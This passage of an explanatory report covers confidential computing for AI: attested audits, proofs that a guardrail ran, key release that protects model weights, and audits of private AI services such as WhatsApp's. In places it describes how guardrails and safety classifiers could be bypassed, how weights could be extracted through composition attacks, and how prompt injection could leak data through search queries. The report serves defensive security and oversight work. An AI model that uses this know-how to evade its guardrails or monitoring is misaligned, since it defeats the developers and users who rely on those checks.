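On the same number of cores, the TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and leave some of its cores outside the TEE. The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the paper's own prices give that ratio for four cores without a TEE, and about 48 with one. Generating 500 replies of 256 tokens, the longest the toxicity test allowed, would take about 19 hours in the TEE and 11 minutes on the GPU. The researchers attribute most of the overhead to the lack of a GPU, and estimate that a version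 on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce it to about five times.

The scores are weak evidence of safety. Only ToxicChat measures harmful output, since MMLU tests knowledge and XSum tests summarising. Twelve toxic replies out of 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4%. The quantized model's MMLU score also varies by four points between the first three columns, which the researchers attribute to randomness in word sampling. A developer could exploit this by repeating the audit and advertising the best run. The protocol publishes a quote at the start of each audit, so an abandoned run should leave a trace in the log. However, the operator controls the network and could block the quote.

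The model may have seen the questions in training, because all three benchmarks are public. Secret questions would prevent this, but a user who sees a hash and a score couldn't tell whether the test was any good. In this design the user has to trust the regulator's judgement of the test, as well as the hardware.

### Whether the test code could leak the weights

Test code that can read a model could copy its weights into the results. Limiting the output to a single score makes this very slow. A three-digit score carries about 10 bits, and the quantized Llama model has about 32 billion, so extracting it would take more than 3 billion audits. If an auditor wants to read the model's replies, the output can carry much more data. Five hundred replies of 256 tokens can carry about 2 million bits, so extracting the whole model would take some 15,000 audits. That is still impractical, but a single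 audit could easily leak a smaller secret, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model.

In *Attestable Audits* the auditor shows the test code only to the regulator, so the developer cannot reduce the risk by reading it first and has to rely on the sandbox and the single score. The design also does not prevent users from extracting information about the model through ordinary prompts, as the paper acknowledges.

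Both parties must also trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and operates the machine. The researchers suggest running the same audit on several companies' TEEs, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. This would improve safety, because a forger would have to defeat whichever TEE the reader trusts. However, the researchers acknowledge that it would weaken security, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs would expose both the weights and the questions.

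### Trials with Anthropic, Google and the safety institutes

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on other organisations' private data, has tried the approach with AI companies and government institutes. Unlike in *Attestable Audits*, both parties using its PySyft system read and approve the test code before it runs, so only the weights and the questions stay secret.

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested PySyft on a rented Microsoft machine that combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Anthropic and the Institute first shared fake versions of their assets in the same format as the real ones. A researcher wrote the test code using the fakes, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The TEE then received the real assets over an encrypted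 channel, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

Neither organisation used anything secret in this trial. GPT-2, a 2019 model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but the computation took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, and the code for a serious evaluation would presumably take much longer to review than the code for these five questions.

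The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which an AI company would not accept for its best models. Trask and colleagues were working on a way to hide it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a later version of the PySyft procedure that lets each party redact parts of the code it uploads. Redaction protects the developer's methods, but the auditor must then approve a program it can't fully read, and whoever wrote the hidden part could change how the model behaves under test.

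The system first handled real confidential data in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group, and the institute used its own. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the trial as a remedy for benchmark contamination, in which a model has already been trained on the test questions.

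The trial shows that a large AI company will put a proprietary model through such a test. However, the TEEs ran on Google's own cloud. The evaluators were hiding their questions from Google, but still had to trust it not to physically attack its own servers. Moving the test to an independent data centre would fix that but give someone else physical access to the machine holding Google's weights.

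Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model from a family that Google released in 2025, although OpenMined's title uses the term "frontier-class". The largest models run across many GPUs. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could leak information about a model, and that large tests would need a plan for scheduling them and splitting the cost.

In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop confidential evaluations. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, but its *Announcement* (2026) reports no trials.

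### Attesting to the data, the training and each answer

Laminator, the property-attestation system for small classifiers, uses a TEE to sign claims about datasets, training runs and single predictions as well as test scores. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built it to make model cards verifiable. These are short documents in which developers describe a model's training data, training method and performance, and readers ordinarily have to take them on trust. Laminator uses a separate SGX enclave for each kind of claim. The enclave that tests models measures accuracy, fairness and robustness to inputs altered to fool the model. Like PAL\*M, Laminator hashes data as it reads them, so an operator can't swap a file between hashing and training.

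A genuine enclave could also sign "accuracy 99%" without running any test if its code were written to do so. The verifier therefore needs a list of which enclave measurements to accept for each claim. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues wrote this list into the verifier's software, but they propose that a trusted organisation issue certificates for the enclaves instead. Some claims also need an outside certificate because a program can't establish them. For example, a program can count the women in a dataset, but it can't determine where the data came from or whether it suits the purpose.

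Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on models that predicted income from census records, age group from photographs of faces, and whether a film review was positive. The largest model had 14.7 million weights, about one five-hundredth as many as the Llama model in *Attestable Audits*. They expected attestation to take little time compared with training or testing a model, but treated single predictions separately because a prediction may take far less time than hashing the model and producing a quote.

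### Proving that a guardrail ran

A developer can pass an audit and later switch off the safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a way for users to check that an AI agent, a model that plans tasks and uses tools, is running the filter its developer advertises. The developer puts the agent inside a public wrapper program that contains the filter, or guardrail, and controls everything that goes in or out. The TEE measures the wrapper and then loads the agent, which stays private. For each answer, the wrapper requests a quote containing a hash of the prompt and the answer. The user recomputes the hash and compares the wrapper's measurement with the published code to confirm that the answer came through this guardrail.

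The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, and made it available as a chatbot on Telegram. To simulate cheating, they changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the quote 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification caught every change. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but the researchers did not simulate attacks on the hardware or attempts to fool the guardrail.

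Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing a quote took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, while an ordinary one that could run the same agent cost about 1 cent. The difference was mainly because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole system in memory. The researchers think the overhead could be worthwhile where users have little reason to trust developers.

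The guardrails are less reliable than the proof that they ran. Llama Guard 3, the researchers' model for detecting unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Like GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, it ran outside the TEE, on a commercial service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The quote therefore shows that the wrapper was programmed to consult the service, but not which model the service ran. The researchers answer that the public code names every outside service, so users can decide whether to trust each one.

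Users need the guardrail's code to interpret the measurement, but once it is public, a malicious developer can study it to find harmful answers that the guardrail lets through. The private agent is another risk because the TEE doesn't measure it. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing the developer to load only text instructions, and they want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested. They say nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

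### Detecting tampering while the model runs

Laminator and proof-of-guardrail both rely on a measurement taken when the software starts, so they can miss an attack on the running program. For example, if a provider keeps a large model and a small one in the same CVM, an attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library could send the small model a request from a customer who paid for the large one, and the measurement would not change.

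*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system meant to catch this. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that every call whose destination is determined at run time, and nearly every write to memory, passes through a monitor. The monitor sits in the CVM's virtual firmware, which the launch measurement covers.

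When a customer asks for the large model, the monitor sets a flag to 1 and allows only that model's code, and the library code it uses, to write the answer. If any other code tries to write it, the monitor sets the flag to 0. The monitor also blocks the rest of the program from changing the flag. The quote covers the request, the answer and the flag, so the customer can reject an answer whose flag is 0. Chantasantitam and colleagues built the monitor's checks from components they had formally verified, because the other protections depend on those checks being correct.

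The EVOLVE prototype runs on Intel TDX. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with a decision tree, a simple model that makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and 2.13 times as long with a small neural network. EVOLVE's threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. The prototype handles programs that run directly on the virtual firmware, without an operating system, but large language models depend on GPUs whose drivers need a kernel. Extending this protection to these models would mean monitoring far more code, including code that runs on the GPU.

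## Protecting model weights by releasing keys only to attested machines

The prototypes above keep a model's weights in a TEE for one test or one conversation. A developer that sells a model has to keep its weights on many machines for months, and some of those machines belong to cloud companies or customers. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the weights of some of the largest models take up a terabyte or more, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. A rogue administrator, a cloud host or a foreign intelligence service could steal the model by copying that file once. The thief could then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

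Encrypting the weights file helps only if the key is safe, and every machine that runs the model needs the key. Key release means giving a machine the key only after checking its attestation quote.

### How a machine obtains the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for releasing keys only to attested machines. The model's owner wants to hide the weights and architecture, the user wants to hide prompts and answers, and the company running the machines wants to assure them both that it can't see any of these. Each of the three treats the other two as possible attackers, and the design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE.

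With the GPU check included, key release works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. A key server encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the server. Both encrypted items go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts a CVM from an agreed software image. The CVM checks the GPU's attestation report and creates a new key pair.
3. The CVM sends the key server the encrypted data key and a quote that contains its public key and a fresh random number from the server.
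4. The key server checks the quote's certificates and compares its measurement with a list of approved images.
5. If everything matches, the server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again for the CVM's public key, and sends it back.
6. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The host carries all these messages but can't read the data key, because only the CVM has the matching private key.

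Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the software image to contain no secrets, so that all three parties can inspect it. The image is a general-purpose loader that can run many models. To show that it matches its source code, the paper recommends a reproducible build, a comparison of the binary with the source, or an image that an independent organisation has built and checked.

### Where to keep the key server

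Whoever controls the key server can decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the developer's account, can change the rules |
| A machine the developer owns | Outside the cloud company's control | The developer has to build a secure key server and check quotes correctly |
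| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

The paper illustrates the first weakness with an attacker who takes over a developer's Amazon administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to gain access, and decrypts them without going through attestation.

Developers also need to remove an old image from the approved list when they find a bug in it. Otherwise, an attacker can start that image, wait for the key to arrive, and exploit the bug. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

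### Models on a customer's own machines

Banks and governments often want to run a model in their own buildings, which puts the weights in the customer's possession. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for this case, divides control among several parties. The model provider decides which measurements are acceptable. A separate key-release authority checks the quotes and releases the keys. The customer decides who may send requests and what the system logs. The operator must keep the machine running but never sees the weights.

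NVIDIA says the parties can usually agree on signed software and measurements without full access to each other's source code, though sensitive deployments may need a source review or a reproducible build. It also lists threats the design does not cover, including a malicious image from the model provider, bugs in the program that runs the model, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attack. The lack of protection against physical attack is serious here because the customer has the machine.

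In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the same problem. The developer signs a set of conditions, and a key broker releases the key to the weights only to a machine that meets them. OPAQUE says it has run this process on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

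The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the code follows the specification, but a developer would still have to test the hardware they plan to use. OPAQUE also accepts that a broker can't detect a quote forged with a stolen attestation key.

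### What RAND's security levels require

*Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers they should withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. SL2 already requires encrypted storage and a key management system. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, which is meant for attackers such as state-sponsored groups. RAND asks for it "when available", because the GPU versions were new in 2024, but reports an overwhelming consensus among experts that it matters. It sets three conditions:

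- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that someone has audited, and that code outputs nothing except the model's responses.

Commercial products have trouble meeting the physical condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet it, and vendors still exclude physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. The condition on the key rules out an ordinary external key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it as requiring the key server to run inside the TEE.

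Auditing the code requires more than checking that no program copies the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", which combine operations that are each harmless. Suppose approved code can multiply a weight matrix by any input and return the result. With the matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the input (1, 0) returns the first column, (1, 3), and the input (0, 1) returns the second, (2, 4). Enough such requests would reveal every weight. The draft calls for future AI chips that control their own memory and check sequences of operations, but says vendors need years to develop such features.

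### Which frontier models use it

Public evidence clearly documents one leading model, Google's Gemini, whose developer relies on confidential computing to protect it on other people's machines. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises version supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company, began offering Gemini on a server with eight GPUs that can run disconnected from the internet. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that this is the full model and that neither Google nor Google Cloud has to own the hardware.

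Driggers says the weights exist only in volatile memory, so they are lost when the power goes off, and that tampering shuts the machine down until it is returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. VentureBeat concludes that even someone with physical possession of the machine can't get the weights, which is a stronger claim than the chip vendors make. The article also doesn't explain how key release works, or where a permanently disconnected machine would get the weights and a key after a power cut erases its model.

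Smaller developers use the technology too. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the company's encrypted service runs models in a CVM and uses an Intel service to check the attestation quotes.

Anthropic has published a design for this but has not said whether Claude runs this way. In November 2025 Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could use their physical access to steal Claude's weights, although Anthropic's safety policy promised protection against corporate espionage. He thought such a theft unlikely. One Anthropic employee replied that the company's protections cover every cloud it uses, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another said the policy excluded this threat. The exchange doesn't settle whether Anthropic uses attested key release.

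Companies don't usually disclose their overall security level either. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### Making the safety classifier a condition of decryption

Key release can also prevent a host from running a model without its safeguards. Suppose image A runs the model behind a safety classifier, and image B runs the model alone. The developer puts only A's measurement on the approved list. A host that starts B gets a valid quote from a genuine chip, but the key server withholds the key because B's measurement is not on the list, and the weights stay encrypted.

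Requiring a classifier to be running before the model will decrypt is most useful on a customer's premises, where the developer can't see what the customer does. A contract can require the customer to leave the classifier on, but the customer could ignore it. Gemini's on-premises version comes with tools that let customers detect harmful content, according to SiliconANGLE. Optional tools are a weaker safeguard than a classifier required for decryption, and neither SiliconANGLE nor VentureBeat reports that Google makes decryption depend on these tools.

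Under RAND's SL3, highly capable models should have no separate interface that avoids monitoring or restrictions. An approved list could enforce that rule on every copy outside the developer's own systems, provided that A's measurement covers the setting that turns C on and A's code cannot bypass C.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's loader should rarely need to change, but developers update classifiers whenever people find new ways past them. If the classifier is part of the image, every update needs a new measurement and a new entry on the list. If it is a separate signed file, the image has to reject old versions, or a host could go back to one with a known weakness. Removing an image from the list only blocks future requests for a key. A machine that is already running has the weights in memory, so the image would have to shut itself down if the key server stopped renewing its permission.

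The same boundary can protect users' prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if the weights can be decrypted only where the prompts are, a thief has to break the protection on the prompts to reach the weights. The misuse classifier then has to run inside the boundary too, because the developer's staff can't read the prompts.

### Who could restrain the developer

The approved list limits what hosts and thieves can do, but a developer who writes the list can add image B at any time. The developer usually also has an unencrypted copy of the weights from training, so doesn't need the key server.

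A second organisation could hold part of the key. The simplest method splits the key K into a random number K1 and a second number K2, so that

K = K1 XOR K2.

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. If K is 1011 and K1 is 0110, then K2 is 1101. Neither half reveals anything about K by itself. The developer keeps K1 and an auditor keeps K2, and each sends its half to a CVM only after checking the quote against its own list. If the auditor has approved A but not B, the developer can't start B through this system. If the auditor's server fails, new machines can't load the model. Schemes in which any two of three holders can rebuild the key avoid this problem, but they let two holders overrule the third.

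Existing products separate some of these roles, though for other purposes. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces that Intel can check quotes for one of Google's confidential-computing services before the customer's keys are released, so that Google doesn't vouch for itself. On Intel chips, this reduces the need to trust Google but adds no check on Intel. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that Google is also introducing a service that lets customers or local partners keep root keys outside its infrastructure. Those keys protect customers' data, but a safety institute could hold a key to model weights in a similar way. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, which prevents a rogue employee from acting alone but doesn't prevent the company from deciding to carry out those operations.

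A shared key restrains the developer only if no unencrypted copy of the weights exists elsewhere. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to prevent even the owner from accessing the weights. The developer can train on well-secured servers and then destroy the unencrypted weights, or train inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave it. An auditor could check the second method by attestation, but not the first, because nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Neither method stops a developer from training another model outside the scheme.

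### What key release does not stop

A customer can copy much of a model's behaviour without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. RAND recommends limiting the number of requests and monitoring for suspicious patterns, but a developer can't monitor a machine that never connects to the internet. Answers can also reveal some of the weights themselves. Researchers have extracted one layer of several OpenAI models through the normal interface. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how hard it would be to extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

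An insider who can approve images can approve a malicious one, and the chip will still produce a valid attestation for it. An attacker who takes over the build system can do the same by adding code to an image before it is measured. RAND therefore wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and at SL4 it adds a delay of about a day so that others can object. As a last defence, it proposes a hardware limit on all data leaving the protected servers, for example 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes, or 400 tokens, a second, which might be enough for a research group but not for a popular chatbot.

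Key release also doesn't protect weights that a thief copies before the developer encrypts them. Training produces intermediate versions, and researchers make copies for debugging and for studying how the model works. RAND notes that many of the researchers' usual tools need full access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude this stage from their design, and give insecure backups as an example of how a developer could lose a model even if its TEEs protect it perfectly.

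The methods used to build a model are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that people can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

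## Private AI services in use and what outside auditors found in them

Several companies already use attested machines to keep users' prompts private, even from their own staff. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests too demanding for a phone. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, runs on Google's own AI chips. Meta's Private Processing uses AMD and NVIDIA chips to summarise WhatsApp messages and help users write them. Meta is also extending it to smart glasses, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Cohere sell private access to language models.

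According to Gloria Z, the Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil designs all have the user's app check a quote from the server and open an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The check is only meaningful if the company also publishes a log of its software releases or lets outsiders audit the code.

The services differ in whom the user has to trust. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its users have to trust one company for every step. WhatsApp's users rely on AMD to certify processors that Meta operates, so Meta can't forge an attestation quote without AMD's help or a stolen key.

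### How a WhatsApp request reaches a machine

Suppose an attacker inside Meta controls one compromised machine and wants to read a particular person's messages. The attacker has to steer that person's requests to that machine. Meta tries to prevent this by hiding from its own routing systems whose request they are handling. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the process:

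1. The phone gets anonymous credentials from Meta. They show that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user, but not which one.
2. The phone encrypts its request and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, an outside network company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request. It removes the address and passes the request on.
3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a machine without knowing who the user is.
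4. The machine creates a key pair and returns a quote. The phone checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection to the machine.
5. A program on that machine, the orchestrator, checks the quotes of the machines that run the language models, sends them the messages and returns the answer.

Anonymity stops an attacker from choosing a victim, but a compromised machine still receives some requests. If it is one of 1,000 machines and Meta's system picks at random, each session has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. Someone who opens 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of reaching it at least once. The messages that reach it may name the people involved.

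The design also depends on Fastly and Meta not pooling what they know. Only a contract prevents this, as Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, an audit report by the security firm Trail of Bits. For some features, the phone uses the anonymous route only to select a machine and then contacts it directly, which may reveal the phone's internet address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection from a pool of a minimum size, with strict limits on retries.

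Web searches leave the protected system. If a question needs recent information, the model writes a query of up to 100 characters, and the TEE sends it in readable form to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine without attaching the user's identity. Meta allows at most five queries per prompt, but 500 characters drawn from a private chat could still reveal a lot. Users can see the queries and turn searching off.

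Search also weakens one of Meta's security arguments. In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in a message manipulate the model that reads it. Meta argues that such an attack can't expose users' data because features built on Private Processing share nothing with outsiders. But search queries go to an outsider, and Meta gives prompt injection as one reason for the five-query limit.

### What the phone checks and what outsiders can inspect

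Before sending any messages, the phone checks AMD's certificates, the random number and the public key in the quote. It also compares the firmware version with a minimum stored in the app. Finally, it requires a signature from Cloudflare, another network company, confirming that Cloudflare has recorded the software's measurement in a transparency log, a public record that companies can add to but shouldn't be able to delete from. Like Cohere's log, it makes special builds for individual users hard to hide, but it doesn't show that the software does what the company claims.

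Researchers can learn only part of what they need from the log. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private, so the public sees only their hashes. Meta may also delay releasing a program, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep secret. When Hess and colleagues checked Meta's fixes, the machine images expired after three weeks, so an image could expire before outsiders saw it. They recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and have an independent reviewer examine any image it has to withhold for longer.

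Users also have to trust Cloudflare, which keeps Meta's transparency log, because the log is a simple list. Many other logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders detect whether the log's keeper has altered or deleted an old entry. Meta told the auditors that an attacker would still have to compromise two separate organisations, and that it planned to add cryptographic checks.

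Cohere has customers do the checking themselves, with a program on their own computers. For machines with AMD processors, the program sends a fresh random number, checks the processor's quote and has an NVIDIA service check the GPU's report. For Intel machines, the program relies on a signed token that comes from Intel's checking service and is valid for a few minutes. Customers who distrust that service can ask Intel for quotes showing that the service runs unmodified code in SGX enclaves.

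The customer's program encrypts each request so that only an attested machine can decrypt it, even if Cohere's load balancer sends it to an unattested one. This wouldn't help if an attacker had compromised an attested machine. WhatsApp's anonymous routing addresses that case.

### What Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before launch. In February 2025, six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the design, infrastructure and code, with full access to the source code and working machines. They reported 28 issues and returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes.

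| Outcome after Meta's fixes | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Two of the high-severity issues came from inputs that the measurement left out. In the first, the machine loaded a file of environment variables after the hardware had taken the measurement. One Linux variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes programs load an extra library when they start. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider could have set it to a library that copied every message to a secret server, and the phone would still have received a valid quote with the expected measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, and their values can't contain the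 slashes needed to write a file path.

The other unmeasured input was the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe the hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory, and the virtual machine would have granted it access. Meta's new bootloader checks the tables against an expected hash, which the launch measurement now covers.

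The auditors also found checks that were missing or ineffective:

- The machines running the language models didn't verify their GPUs' attestation reports.
- The phone believed the firmware version stated in the quote. Compromised old firmware could have claimed to be up to date. The phone now compares the version with the one in AMD's certificate for the chip's key.
- The quote contained no fresh random number. An attacker who broke into one machine once could have saved its quote and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and reused them indefinitely.
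- Meta could have given different users different encryption keys for the anonymous route, and then recognised a user by the key. Fastly now distributes the keys.

Meta resolved all four problems, but its fix for the missing random number left a related weakness. Meta put the random number from the phone's opening TLS message into the quote, which prevents replay. Sardar and colleagues later found that this number is one of seven values that are insecure against relay attacks. In 2026 Trail of Bits recommended using a value derived from the whole handshake instead, but Meta's October 2026 white paper still describes using the random number from the opening message.

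Trail of Bits writes in its 2026 summary that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but two of the high-severity issues were only partly resolved. In one, a phone would accept an attestation quote from any genuine AMD chip running the right software, including a chip outside Meta's data centres, which makes diversion attacks possible. Meta now records its chips' certificates in Cloudflare's log. The log helps outsiders notice if Meta uses a chip that is publicly known to be compromised, but it doesn't let them verify that the listed chips are intact.

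The other partly resolved issue was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the machine images from source code. Meta has moved part of the system to open-source software and tightened its build process, but the images were still not fully reproducible at the last fix review. Researchers therefore have to analyse the binaries, which is much harder than reading source code.

Meta chose not to fix eight issues of low or informational severity. One lets an observer see the length of an encrypted answer. Another is that the hashes of private files, such as models, don't record how the files are arranged, so different contents can have the same hash. Meta replied that these files can't contain code that the machine would run.

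### How much assurance the audits give

A second firm, NCC Group, spent longer auditing WhatsApp's message summaries. According to its *Public Report* (2025), specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI worked on the audit for 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 vulnerabilities in the report, which makes 49 across the two audits. CyberInsider summarises the report's conclusion as that the system has strong privacy protections but relies on critical dependencies and can still be attacked in some ways.

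The audits are good evidence that Meta built the protections it describes. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that it kept them afterwards. But the bugs they found show that, before the audit, a valid attestation quote would have been poor evidence of privacy. Trail of Bits considers the bugs implementation flaws that other companies are likely to repeat, and recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

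An audit can't show that no serious bugs remain, and this one excluded some important risks. The auditors attempted no physical attacks, although they assumed that Meta's engineers might have lasting physical access to the machines. They also didn't review the AMD and NVIDIA firmware, Fastly's relay or Cloudflare's monitoring. They recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers and a documented chain of custody for every processor, so that nobody could add a chip whose keys had already been extracted.

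The software has also changed since the audits. Meta releases a new base image every week. At that rate, it would have released more than 80 between the end of the February 2025 review and the October 2026 white paper. Hess and colleagues called their infrastructure review a point-in-time assessment and advised Meta to commission others. Outsiders can't reproduce the images, so they can't confirm for themselves that a current image was built from code the auditors read.

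Some privacy advocates doubt that better audits would be enough. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that confidential cloud computing is unreliable against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, are also less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device. Local processing removes the need to trust Meta's servers, but a phone can run only small models.

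### Misuse that the provider can't see

AI companies usually look for misuse by scanning conversations, having staff read suspicious ones and searching for patterns across accounts. They lose most of this ability if they can't read the conversations, so a system that protects users asking about an illness also protects users asking how to make a weapon.

The conflict sharpened in May 2026, when Meta launched Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI through WhatsApp. Users have little opportunity to obtain dangerous information from message summaries, but much more from an open-ended chatbot. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that the first version was text-only and that Meta planned a second feature, Side Chat, to give users private AI help inside their existing conversations.

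Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, thought people's questions to an AI should remain private but worried about a lack of accountability for its answers. The BBC report quoting him, carried by MyJoyOnline, mentions wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies including OpenAI and Google. A record of the conversation could be central to such a case. If the company never had one and the user's copy has disappeared, a court may be unable to determine what the chatbot said.

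Privacy can also protect people from harm. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz argues that someone who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. Barczentewicz also supports giving AI chats something like the confidentiality people have with lawyers and doctors, and thinks the case for this is strongest if the provider is technically unable to read the chats.

### Putting the safeguards inside the TEE

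Gloria Z argues that privacy and misuse prevention are compatible if the safeguards run in the same protected environment as the model. The measured software would send every prompt through a safety classifier and pass any flagged conversation to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a user is old enough without revealing who they are.

The software would also record each run's metadata and computing use, and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. An auditor would check the code, the attestation quotes and the log without reading anyone's chats. Gloria Z suggests that outsiders could use the same method to check whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance.

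This could work well for blocking clearly dangerous requests. Ambiguous cases are harder because serious misuse is rare and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million daily conversations involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. If a second AI system then kept 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the innocent ones, 81 and about 100 would remain. More than half of the people the service acted against would still be innocent, and the real share could be higher because two language models may make the same mistakes.

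Someone might therefore have to read the remaining conversations. If the TEE releases them to the provider's staff, the service is no longer private for those users, and whoever sets the classifier's threshold controls how many chats leave the TEE. If it doesn't release them, wrongly blocked users have nobody to appeal to, and the police learn nothing about a user planning an attack.

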